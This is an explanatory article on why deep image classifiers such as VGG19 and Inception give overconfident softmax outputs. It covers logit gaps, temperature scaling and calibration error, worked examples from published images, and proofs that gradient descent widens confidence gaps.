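# Softmax Overconfidence in Deep Classifiers

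## How a classifier turns scores into probabilities

A deep image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as breeds of dog or types of clothing. For each picture, its softmax function gives every class a number between zero and one. The numbers add up to one, and people usually read them as probabilities. Softmax overconfidence is the tendency of the highest number to be larger than the classifier's accuracy justifies. For example, a classifier might repeatedly give its first choice 95% but be right only 80% of the time. Interest in the problem grew after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found it in most of the networks they tested in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). Overconfidence matters when people act on the number. A hospital might pass a case to a doctor when a diagnostic network's confidence is low, which helps only if the network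 is more likely to be wrong in those cases.

A single output can also look wrong. For example, a classifier might give 98% to one class and 2% to another when the photograph seems to fit both about equally well. This may or may not be overconfidence, because a model's top probabilities can be accurate on average even if the gap between the top two classes is wrong for a particular photograph, or the reverse.

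### Features, logits and the softmax

Most of a network's layers turn an image's pixels into a list of numbers, called *features*, that helped separate the classes in training. The last layer turns these features into a score for each class, called a *logit*. It multiplies each feature by a weight specific to that feature and class, adds up the products for each class, and usually adds a constant. VGG19, a well-known image classifier, feeds 4,096 features into this layer and has a thousand classes, so it computes a thousand logits for each image. A logit can be negative or greater than 1, so it is not yet a probability.

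The softmax raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the softmax value of class $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The highest softmax value is the model's *confidence*, and the class with the second-highest value is the *runner-up*. *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an example with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.09. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of 21%, 69% and 10%.

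The name "softmax" comes from Bridle's *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks* (1990), which grew out of speech recognition. Bridle wanted outputs that could serve as a probability distribution over classes, which means positive numbers that sum to one. The exponential formula guarantees that, keeps the scores in their original order, and works as a smooth version of picking the maximum, hence "soft max". An untrained network with random weights uses the same formula and produces numbers that look just as much like probabilities, so any reason to treat the outputs as probabilities has to come from training.

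In training, each picture comes with a *one-hot label*, a list with a 1 for the labelled class and a 0 for every other. The usual loss, *cross-entropy*, is minus the logarithm of the softmax value of the labelled class. If the label of the picture above is chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If the label is dog, the loss is −log 0.10, or 2.30. Training changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The slope of the loss for each logit is the softmax value for that class minus its label value. With chicken as the label, the three slopes are 0.21, −0.31 and 0.10, so a training step pushes the chicken logit up and the other two down, each in proportion to the size of its slope.

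A blurry photograph might appear many times in the training data, labeled "shirt" 60% of the time and "T-shirt" 40% of the time. If $q$ is the softmax value of "shirt", each copy labeled "shirt" pushes the shirt logit up by $1 - q$, and each copy labeled "T-shirt" pushes it down by $q$. The pushes cancel when $0.6(1-q) = 0.4q$, which gives $q = 0.6$ and an average loss of 0.67. If the classifier instead gives 98% to "shirt" and 2% to "T-shirt", the average loss is 1.58, because each copy labeled "T-shirt" then has a loss of 3.9.

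The same argument works for any number of classes. Let $p_i$ be the *true class probability*, how often class $i$ is the right label for inputs exactly like this one. The average loss on such inputs is $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$. This exceeds its minimum by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when $q_i = p_i$ for every class and positive otherwise. *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities* (Richard and Lippmann, 1991) gives a short proof of this for networks whose outputs need not sum to one, and *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network* (Xie, 2025) covers softmax outputs.

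The correct probabilities minimize the loss, but training may not reach that minimum. Richard and Lippmann's conditions are enough training data, a network complex enough to represent the probabilities, and classes that appear in training as often as they will in use. In *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers*, Rahimi, Mensink and colleagues (2020) point out that the theorem is about the minimum over all possible functions from pictures to probabilities, which training rarely finds. If it always did, there would be little point in research on network architectures. Real training sets also seldom contain the same picture twice. When a picture appears once, with one label, there are no conflicting labels, so the loss on that picture keeps falling as the predicted probability of its label rises to 100%.

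### Only differences between logits count

Suppose the top logit is 22, the runner-up's is 18, and every other class is so far below that it hardly counts. The scores look close: 18 is more than four fifths of 22. But the ratio of the two scores plays no part in the softmax. Divide one softmax value by another and the shared denominator cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{q_A}{q_B} = e^{\,z_A - z_B}$$

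If a two-class classifier's logits differ by 4, the odds in favor of the higher-scoring class are $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, which gives probabilities of 98.2% and 1.8%. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so logits of 4 and 0 give the same result as logits of 1,004 and 1,000. Each additional point of difference, or *logit gap*, multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

*Temperature scaling* uses this property directly. Before the softmax, it divides all the logits, and therefore the gaps between them, by one positive number $T$, called the temperature.

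| Temperature | Logits | Gap | Odds | Top class | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 and 18 | 4 | 55 to 1 | 98.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 11 and 9 | 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 4 | 5.5 and 4.5 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 27% |

As $T$ grows, the probabilities approach equal shares for all classes. As it shrinks towards zero, the top class's probability approaches 1. Changing $T$ doesn't change the order of the classes, so the model's accuracy stays the same. Guo and colleagues choose $T$ after training, leaving the network's weights unchanged. They run the network on labelled images that it did not train on and take the value of $T$ with the lowest cross-entropy. This takes a fraction of a second because there is only one number to find. The method often removes much of the average overconfidence, but it applies the same $T$ to every image. If two images each have a score gap of 4, and that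 gap is too wide for the first but correct for the second, no temperature can correct the first without making the second wrong.

The remaining classes affect the top two classes' percentages but not the odds between them. Suppose the top two of VGG19's thousand classes have logits of 22 and 18, and the other 998 have 14 each. Each of the 998 has a negligible probability, but together they take about a quarter of the total. The top class falls to 74% and the runner-up to 1.4%, while the ratio between them stays at 55 to 1. A classifier can therefore have fairly modest confidence in its top class even when that class is far ahead of the runner-up.

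### Comparable support, by what measure?

When two classes seem to have comparable support, a lot depends on what is doing the supporting. The training set may contain equally many pictures of both. The logits may be close. The picture itself may contain as much visible evidence for one class as for the other. Or people who label the picture may split evenly between them. These can come apart, and Bayes' rule shows how. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, use it in its logarithmic form, which for a picture $x$ and classes $A$ and $B$ is

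$$\log\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log\frac{p(x \mid A)}{p(x \mid B)}$$

The logit gap estimates the left side. The first term on the right is the log of the *prior odds*, which measure how common $A$ is relative to $B$ before the picture is considered. In practice, these are usually the odds in the training set. The second term is the log of the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more often pictures like this one appear among $A$s than among $B$s.

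Equal class frequencies make the prior term zero but don't affect the likelihood term, which can grow quickly because independent pieces of evidence add up on the log scale. Suppose a picture has four details that are independent within each class, and each is 2.7 times as common among $A$s as among $B$s. One detail alone gives odds of only 2.7 to 1, but all four together give a gap of about 4, or odds of about 55 to 1.

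A wide gap between scores is not in itself overconfidence, because a calibrated classifier can produce such gaps often. According to a theorem that Noé and colleagues present, if calibrated log likelihood ratios follow a bell curve with mean $m$ on pictures of class $A$, the variance must be $2m$. On pictures of class $B$, the curve has the same variance and mean $-m$. If $m$ is 4 and the classes are equally common, half of the pictures of class $A$ have a gap of 4 or more. The correct output for them is therefore 98% or higher, even though the classifier gets about 8% of all pictures wrong.

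The prior term can make a model miscalibrated in a new setting. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains that a classifier's outputs depend on the class frequencies in its training data, or on the class weights if the training loss used any, so they may be miscalibrated where the frequencies differ. Richard and Lippmann's remedy, which needs no retraining, is to divide each output by the class's frequency in training and multiply it by the class's frequency in use. The results are then rescaled to sum to one. The equivalent correction to the logits, used in *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026), is to add the log of the ratio of the new frequency to the old. Suppose the model that gave the earlier picture logits of 22 for $A$ and 18 for $B$ was trained on equal numbers of each class, but is used where $B$ is ten times as common as $A$. The gap between the logits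 shrinks by log 10, or about 2.3, and the probabilities change from 98% and 2% to roughly 85% and 15%. $B$ would have to be about 55 times as common as $A$ for the two to be equally likely. The correction is only as good as the estimate of the old prior, and *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the prior a network has effectively learned can differ from the class frequencies, so it is better estimated from the network's own predictions.

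Softmax classification assumes that each picture belongs to exactly one class, so its probabilities estimate which label a picture has, not which objects it contains. If photographs of a dog with a tennis ball are labeled "dog" 98% of the time and "tennis ball" 2% of the time, the correct output for such a photograph is 98% "dog" and 2% "tennis ball", even though both objects are present. Classifiers meant to detect every object in a picture usually have a separate yes-or-no output for each class.

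*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) describes another version of calibration, in which each softmax value should match the share of annotators who chose that class for that image. If annotators split evenly between two classes, a softmax output of 98% and 2% fails this test, whatever single label the dataset records. The votes may differ from the true class probabilities, though. For example, people might split evenly over a type of blurry photograph that shows a wolf nine times out of ten.

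### Calibration and its blind spots

Checking whether a particular model's probabilities are accurate requires comparing them with results. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) states that a low calibration error, not the softmax formula, justifies calling the outputs probabilities. A model has good *calibration* if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. If a model makes 100 predictions at 95% confidence and 80 of them are right, it is *overconfident* at that level by 15 percentage points. If 99 were right, it would be *underconfident*.

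A *reliability diagram* shows this for a whole test set. It sorts predictions into groups, or bins, by confidence, and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's lie below it. The usual one-number summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average distance from the diagonal with each bin weighted by its size:

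$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

where bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $n$ predictions. Add to the 100 predictions above another 100 at 60%, of which 60 are right. The ECE is half of 15 points plus half of nothing, or 7.5 points.

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each group of predictions, so it doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions with an average confidence of 95%, of which 80 are right, and another 100 with an average confidence of 60%, of which 75 are right. The first group is overconfident by 15 points and the second is underconfident by 15 points, so the ECE is 15 points. But over all 200 predictions, average confidence and accuracy are both 77.5%. A high ECE is evidence of miscalibration but doesn't show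 its direction, which requires a reliability diagram or the average confidence minus accuracy.

ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Pavlovic sorts nine predictions into five bins and gets an ECE of about 0.104. With ten bins, the same predictions give about 0.176. Nine predictions is a very small sample, but the same problem occurs in larger samples when some bins hold few predictions. A low ECE doesn't mean that a model is useful, either. If seven out of ten pictures show cats, a model that answers "cat, 70%" for every picture has an ECE of zero.

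For the gap between the top two classes, the more serious limit of ECE is that it uses only the top class and ignores every other number in the output, as *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) illustrates. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) ranks top-class calibration as the weakest notion of calibration in use. Suppose that on each of 100 pictures a model gives 80% to its first choice, 15% to the runner-up and 5% to everything else, and that the first choice is right on 80 of them. The top class is then calibrated. On the other 20 pictures, the runner-up could be right 15 times, as it should be, or 20 times, or never, and the ECE would be the same. Pavlovic gives the example of a car that must classify a shape as a person, an animal or no creature at all. Two models might give "no creature" the same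 probability but rank the other two classes differently, and the car should perhaps not act the same way in both cases.

Class-wise and multi-class calibration are stricter definitions. Class-wise calibration checks each class's softmax values separately. Multi-class calibration requires that, among all pictures with the same full list of softmax values, the fraction belonging to each class equals that class's softmax value. Rahimi and colleagues show that a model with this property is also calibrated at every rank, so the second-ranked class, for example, is correct as often as its softmax value implies.

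Calibration describes groups of pictures, so a calibrated model can still give the wrong probabilities for individual ones. Suppose a model gives 95% and 5% to the same two classes for each of 100 pictures. For 90 of them the true probabilities are 100% and 0%, and for the other ten they are 50% and 50%. On average, the top class is right 95 times and the runner-up five times, so the model is calibrated for both classes. But on the ten ambiguous pictures, it gives odds of 19 to 1 when the true odds are even. To detect this error, an experimenter needs more than one label per picture or some other way to identify the ambiguous pictures, such as data whose true probabilities are known.

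### Two kinds of uncertainty

Those ten pictures are ambiguous because the classes overlap. The same picture can go with either label, so even somebody who knew the true class probabilities would be unsure. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty, while *epistemic* uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Most English speakers would put even odds on both, but a dictionary would settle only the meaning of the word. For a network that reads handwritten digits, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, give a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 as an example of aleatoric uncertainty and a picture of a shirt as an example of epistemic uncertainty.

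Whether two classes overlap depends on what the input records. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but separate cleanly when another is added. Similarly, a sharper photograph might show whether a garment is a shirt or a T-shirt.

Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this definition fails. In Young's counterexample, there are two kinds of input. The training data contains only the first kind, whose labels are coin flips. Inputs of the second kind all share one label, which a single coin flip fixed in advance. More data of the first kind never helps to predict that label, but one labelled example of the second kind reveals it, so the uncertainty about it is plainly due to ignorance and not class overlap. It is safer to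 follow *JUCAL* (2026) and define epistemic uncertainty as not knowing the true class probabilities, and to treat the effect of more data as a separate matter.

A single list of softmax values cannot distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman note, since 50% against 50% is a sensible output for both the coin and the Swahili word. Where classes overlap within the training data, the correct output is well defined and minimizes cross-entropy, but far from the training data, the loss puts almost no constraint on the output. Richard and Lippmann's simulations showed a small version of this. They trained three types of network on problems with a single input number and two or three classes, where they knew the true probabilities. With 4,000 examples per class, the outputs matched those probabilities closely where inputs were common and least well where inputs were rare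 for every class. The shirt shown to the digit network is an extreme case of a rare input, where no digit is the right label but the ten softmax values still have to add up to one.

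## Single images where the top class far outscores a plausible runner-up

VGG19 is a good place to look for a real example. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman introduced it in 2014, along with the slightly smaller VGG16. The number in each name is how many layers have trainable weights. According to *Plant Species Classification Using Transfer Learning by Pretrained Classifier VGG-19* (2022), VGG19 has 16 convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, and three fully connected layers. VGG16 has three fewer convolutional layers. Both networks sort a color image of 224 by 224 pixels into the thousand classes of ImageNet, a public collection whose standard training set has about 1.2 million labeled photographs. Many of the classes look alike. About 60 are birds, and even more are dog breeds.

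According to OpenVINO's *vgg19* page, the labeled class scores highest on 71.1% of test images and is among the top five on 89.8%. It therefore ranks second to fifth on nearly 19% of the images.

Published examples of VGG19 scoring one class far above an equally plausible runner-up, with both scores printed, are hard to find and may not exist. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, run VGG19 on individual photographs but publish heatmaps without class scores. *Prostate Segmentation from Ultrasound Images using Residual Fully Convolutional Network* (2019) gives "97% cat and 0.3% dog" as an illustration of the sort of output VGG19's softmax produces, not as a measurement. The measured cases come from VGG-16 and Google's Inception networks.

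### Elephants and tuskers

The closest VGG-16 case is in the code for an earlier edition of François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. Given a photograph of two African elephants, VGG-16 assigns 90.9% to "African elephant", 8.6% to "tusker" and 0.4% to "Indian elephant".

The logit gap between two classes is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their printed probabilities. The gap between African elephant and tusker is ln(0.909/0.086), or about 2.4, and the gap between African elephant and Indian elephant is about 5.3. The calculation can't recover the logits themselves.

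"Tusker" can mean any animal with tusks, including a wild boar, but it seems a plausible runner-up to "African elephant" because ImageNet's pictures for the class usually show elephants. In *ImageNet needs more Wild Boar Photos*, the blogger dgarmat looked at 25 of the training pictures and found that most showed elephants and none looked like boars. On dgarmat's own photograph of an African elephant, VGG-16 gave 55.0% to "tusker", 27.5% to "Indian elephant" and 17.3% to "African elephant". The network thus favored "tusker" over "African elephant" by about three to one on this photograph, though it had favored "African elephant" by more than ten to one on another photograph.

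Chollet's example shows that a standard trained network can give one class ten times the probability of another that may describe the animal just as well. That gap would be correct if the people who labeled ImageNet called photographs like this one "African elephant" about ten times as often as "tusker", even if both names fit. One photograph with one label isn't enough to tell whether they did.

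Such examples also don't show how common the pattern is, because authors choose their pictures. Chollet wanted to demonstrate a heatmap, and dgarmat was writing about a mistake. Measuring how often a wide gap occurs requires looking at the top two scores across a whole dataset. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) does this for a network that classifies eye scans, with separate plots for the training, validation and test images. All three plots include a group of scans on which the true class has a fairly low probability and the highest-scoring wrong class has a comparatively large one.

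### A spaniel and a kitten

In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022) ran Inception V3, which uses the same thousand classes, on a photograph of a cocker spaniel and a kitten, and printed the 17 highest scores. "Cocker spaniel" came first with 56.8% and "toy poodle" second with 8.0%, a logit gap of about 2. "Persian cat", which the authors also count as correct, came sixteenth with 0.5%. The fifteen classes ahead of it were all dog breeds and together scored about 80%.

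The poodle has the second-highest score, after the spaniel, but the picture contains no poodle, so a gap of 2 in the spaniel's favor is hardly a fault. The picture does contain a kitten, and the odds favor the spaniel over the kitten by 116 to 1.

Leventi-Peetz and Östreich noticed that the network's heatmap for "Persian cat" highlighted the animals' paws and not the cat's head, so they cropped out the paws and ran the network again. The cat rose from sixteenth place to second. Their text gives its new probability as 30%, but their table gives 0.030, or 3%. The table is more likely to be right, since it lists results from two machines and both round to 0.030. At 3%, the spaniel (now at 43.4%) still leads by about 14 to 1, whereas at 30% it would lead by only 1.4 to 1.

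Even with the smaller figure, the crop cut the spaniel's lead over the cat by a factor of eight, although the paws are little help in telling the two animals apart. In Xception, a related network, the same crop instead lowered the cat from eleventh place to thirteenth. The two networks also ranked the classes differently for a photograph of a chow with a cat. Inception V3 gave the chow 30%, put a Labrador second and put the tabby cat third with 2.4%. Xception also put the chow first, but its next three classes were all cats.

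The result can depend on the computer that trains the network. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich trained a small dog-or-cat classifier on two machines, using the same code, the same 2,000 training images and the same random seeds. The two copies had almost the same accuracy, 84.9% and 83.6%, but one gave 88% to "dog" for a photograph of a chow and the other gave 76% to "cat". With a second, more elaborate design, one copy classified the chow correctly and another gave 100% to "cat". Therefore, when one trained network produces a wide gap on a picture, another network of the same design may produce a narrow gap, or a wide one in favor of the other class.

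### One photograph at three brightness levels

Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling*, multiplied every pixel value in a photograph by the same number and recorded VGG-16's confidence. It was 87.9% at 0.7 times the original values, 92.5% at the original values, and 96.9% at 1.3 times. The odds on the top class against all the others combined rose from about 7 to 1 to about 31 to 1. They didn't report the runner-up's score, so the gap between the top two classes is unknown.

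If brightness carries no information about what the photograph shows, the true class probability is the same in all three versions, so at most one of the three confidences can match it. This is stronger evidence of a fault than the elephant example, but it can't show which confidences are wrong or whether the original 92.5% is too high or too low.

Subramanya and colleagues attribute the rise to a scaling of the pixels that carries through every layer to the logits and widens the gaps between them. Exact scaling would need a network without bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its sums, and VGG-16 has them. If multiplying the pixels by 0.7 had also multiplied every logit by 0.7, the confidence would have dropped to 85.3% with a single rival class, and further with several. It dropped only to 87.9%, which is a change in the direction they describe but smaller than exact scaling would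 produce.

### Two objects in one picture

Softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so a classifier can't give a high probability to two classes at once. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture containing one of each and gives 50% to each class. The network may have found clear signs of both animals, even though the equal split looks like complete indecision. With a separate output for each class, it might have given 90% to both.

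The same competition can make a well-supported class look negligible. Suppose the logits are 6 for "dog" and 2 for "cat". A separate yes-or-no output for each class, which turns a logit $z$ into $e^z/(1+e^z)$, would give 99.8% for the dog and 88% for the cat. The softmax gives 98.2% and 1.8%. But a low softmax value doesn't show that a class was well supported, because logits of 2 and −2 produce the same softmax values, while separate outputs would give the cat only 12%. So the kitten's 0.5% could come from a low cat logit in Inception V3, or from a high one with an even higher spaniel logit.

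A photograph of two objects can also produce close scores. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran an Inception network on a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar. The network gave 32% to "electric guitar", 24% to "acoustic guitar" and 21% to "Labrador". The top class was wrong, but all three were plausible. Their explanation method, which finds the image patches that most support each class, attributed "electric guitar" to the fretboard.

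| Picture | Network | Top class | Other class | Odds | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two African elephants | VGG-16 | African elephant, 90.9% | tusker, 8.6% | 10.6 to 1 | 2.4 |
| Another African elephant | VGG-16 | tusker, 55.0% | Indian elephant, 27.5% | 2.0 to 1 | 0.7 |
| Spaniel and kitten | Inception V3 | cocker spaniel, 56.8% | toy poodle, 8.0% | 7.1 to 1 | 2.0 |
| Spaniel and kitten | Inception V3 | cocker spaniel, 56.8% | Persian cat, 0.5% | 116 to 1 | 4.8 |
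| Same, without paws | Inception V3 | cocker spaniel, 43.4% | Persian cat, 3.0% | 14 to 1 | 2.7 |
| Chow and cat | Inception V3 | chow, 30% | tabby cat, 2.4% | 12.5 to 1 | 2.5 |
| Dog and guitar | Inception | electric guitar, 32% | acoustic guitar, 24% | 1.3 to 1 | 0.3 |
| Dog and guitar | Inception | electric guitar, 32% | Labrador, 21% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.4 |

The top class's confidence is a poor guide to its lead over a plausible runner-up. "Chow", at 30%, leads "tabby cat" by about the same ratio as "African elephant", at 91%, leads "tusker". "Electric guitar" has slightly higher confidence than "chow" but almost no lead.

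ImageNet training may also leave a model's lower-ranked predictions somewhat arbitrary. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compares models' predictions with a set of acceptable labels for each image and finds that second and third predictions are much less accurate than first ones. It points out that the models train with a single label per image, so their secondary predictions "could very well be unconstrained and fairly meaningless."

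### Evidence before and after the softmax

If most of what is visible in the elephant photograph fits all the elephant classes, where does the gap come from? Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues investigated this in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (2017), using AlexNet, an older ImageNet network. Their method replaces a small patch of the image with plausible alternatives, drawn from a statistical model of the surrounding pixels, and measures how much a class's score changes on average. Repeating this across the image gives a map of the evidence for and against the class.

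For a picture of an elephant, AlexNet's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The maps for the three logits looked similar because mostly the same features identify each kind, but the maps for the three softmax values looked different, and the ears made the crucial difference. Chollet's heatmap for VGG-16, which also starts from the softmax value, strongly highlights the calf's ears, and Chollet suggests this is probably how the network tells African from Indian elephants.

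The slope of the softmax explains why the maps differ. Let $x$ be some feature of the image. In a two-class problem, the effect of $x$ on the softmax value of class $A$ is

$$\frac{\partial q_A}{\partial x} = q_A\, q_B \left(\frac{\partial z_A}{\partial x} - \frac{\partial z_B}{\partial x}\right)$$

If a trunk raises both logits by the same amount, however large, the two terms in the bracket cancel and the probabilities don't change. Only features that favor one class over the other affect them. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the version for any number of classes. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves a matching result for Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method that Chollet uses, as do Leventi-Peetz and Östreich. The heatmap for a class's softmax value is the sum of the differences between that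 class's logit heatmap and each other class's, with each difference weighted by the other class's softmax value.

A person may think an elephant photograph fits two names almost equally well, while a network scores one far above the other. Neither is necessarily wrong, because the network's output depends on the few details that distinguish the two classes, and those details may justify a wide gap. A heatmap cannot show whether the ears in Chollet's photograph justify odds of 209 to 1 against "Indian elephant".

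The subtraction also applies when the two classes belong to different objects. Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida (2019), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, built a heatmap method for VGG-16 around the gradient of the softmax. It starts with a positive value for the target class and a negative value for every other class, in proportion to that class's softmax value. In the "spider web" heatmap for a picture of a spider on its web, the method removed almost the whole spider. Raising the spider's logit lowers the probability of "spider web", even though a spider is hardly evidence against a web. Zintgraf and colleagues report a stranger case from GoogLeNet, in which parts of a cockatoo's body counted against "cockatoo", most likely because they supported the second-placed class, "white wolf".

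Heatmaps computed before the softmax also have a weakness, which Lerma and Lucas demonstrated on VGG19. They summed the activations in the top left corner of the last pooling layer, multiplied the total by 10, and added the result to all thousand logits. Because every class received the same number, the softmax values and heatmaps didn't change for any image, but the logit heatmaps now highlighted the top left corner, whether the class was "soccer ball" or "maze". Further training wouldn't undo the change, because the loss depends only on the softmax values, so its gradient with respect to the added number is zero. Since training fixes the differences between logits but not their common level, part of the resemblance between the three AlexNet logit maps for elephants could come from a shift shared by all classes rather than anything specific to elephants.

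But softmax maps aren't always the better choice. The factor $q_A q_B$ is 0.25 when two classes each have a probability of 50%, but only about 0.02 when the probabilities are 98% and 2%, so the signal fades as confidence rises. Lerma and Lucas therefore conclude that logits may work better for Grad-CAM and similar methods.

### What a score of 100% can hide

Estimating a logit gap from probabilities also becomes unreliable when the top probability is close to 1. A reported confidence of 0.99 could be rounded from anything between 0.985 and 0.995, so the odds for the top class against all others could be anywhere from 66 to 1 to 199 to 1. In 32-bit arithmetic, the top probability in a two-class softmax rounds to exactly 1 once the gap passes about 17, so all larger gaps give the same value.

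Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018), in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*, made images with identical confidence but very different logits. They started with a photograph of an arctic fox, which ResNet-50 classified correctly with 99% confidence, and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the logit for "radio". Images altered to cause a mistake are called *adversarial examples*. Three altered versions all received a confidence of 1 for "radio", but their logits for "radio" were about 100, 500 and 4,000. On the genuine images in ImageNet's validation set, the network's highest logit for any class was about 52, and its highest for "radio" was about 23.

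Logits help to catch these particular fakes, but they are hard to interpret on their own. In a follow-up, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019) built a detector that flags any image whose top logit is far above the usual range for its class. They had to set a separate threshold for each class because that range varies between classes. It also differs greatly between VGG-16 and ResNet-50. A high softmax value doesn't require a high logit either, since the other classes' logits may simply be low (*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, 2025).

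Ozbulak and colleagues also produced images with a narrow gap between the top two classes. They adjusted the images to raise two logits at once in VGG-16, always pushing harder on whichever class was behind. The network's confidence stayed at about 60%, which looks like an uncertain choice between two classes, while the top logit kept climbing. The images also became steadily better at fooling ResNet-50, which was not used to make them.

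## Proofs that training and network structure drive confidence up

Nobody knows the true class probabilities for a picture of two elephants, so we can't tell from the photographs above whether a wide gap was wrong. A proof avoids this problem by assuming those probabilities. The mathematician specifies where the data come from and how the classifier trains, then derives the classifier's confidence. But most of the classifiers in these proofs are far simpler than VGG19. They usually have a single layer, like the last layer of a deep network whose features no longer change.

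### Training data that a classifier can fit perfectly

For a labelled picture, let $\Gamma_m$ be the labelled class's logit minus the logit of class $m$. The cross-entropy depends only on these gaps, an identity on which *Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (2026) builds its analysis:

$$\text{loss} = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{m} e^{-\Gamma_m}\Bigr)$$

where the sum runs over the other classes. Every term in the sum is positive however large the gaps are, so the loss can approach zero but can't reach it. Once the labelled class scores highest on every training picture, all the gaps are positive. Doubling the last layer's weights and constants then doubles every gap and lowers the loss on every picture. With two classes, for example, widening the gap from 4 to 8 cuts the loss from 0.018 to 0.0003. No set of weights is the best one, since twice those weights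 would always be better.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out how gradient descent, the basic training method, behaves when the data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some weight vector $w_*$ classifies every training picture correctly. They also assume a small, fixed step size and no penalty on large weights. With two classes, we can flip the signs of one class's features so that weights $w$ classify picture $n$, with features $x_n$, correctly exactly when $w \cdot x_n > 0$.

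A short proof shows that the weights grow forever. Each training picture pushes the weights in the direction of its own features $x_n$, with a strength that falls as its gap widens but never reaches zero. These pushes all have a positive component along $w_*$, so they can't cancel out, and the slope of the loss is nonzero at every finite setting of the weights. But gradient descent with small enough steps always brings the slope toward zero, which can happen only if the weights grow without limit and every training picture's gap goes to infinity.

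The growth is slow. After $t$ steps, the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training picture a gap of at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost every dataset. The logarithm comes from the weakening pushes. A picture with a gap of $m$ pushes with a strength of about $e^{-m}$. A gap of $\log t$ grows by about $1/t$ per step, which is exactly $e^{-\log t}$.

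The simplest example has one feature, one weight and two training pictures: a shirt with a feature value of 1 and a T-shirt with a feature value of −1. The gap on both pictures equals the weight $w$, and a step of size 1 adds $1/(1+e^w)$ to it. Starting from zero, training goes like this:

| Steps | Gap | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 91% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 99% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
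| 10,000 | 9.2 | 99.99% | 0.0001 |

Training for ten times as many steps adds about 2.3 to the gap, which multiplies the odds by about ten. Suppose that only 90% of garments with a feature value of 1 are shirts, and that the training set happened to include one of those shirts. The correct gap is then log 9, or 2.2. The gap passes that value at the tenth training step and keeps growing.

Soudry and colleagues prove a similar theorem for any number of classes. On every training picture, the labelled class ends up ahead of every other class by at least about $\log t$. If the last layer of VGG-16 could separate its training data and trained for long enough, the probability of "tusker" would fall towards 0% on every training picture labelled "African elephant", even where both names suit the animal.

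Finite precision limits how far training on a computer can follow the theorem. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* (2026) describes earlier work on "softmax collapse", in which the logits grow until rounding errors make the gradient exactly zero and learning stalls. The shirt classifier would need around 24 million steps to reach a gap of 17, where 32-bit arithmetic rounds its confidence to 1.

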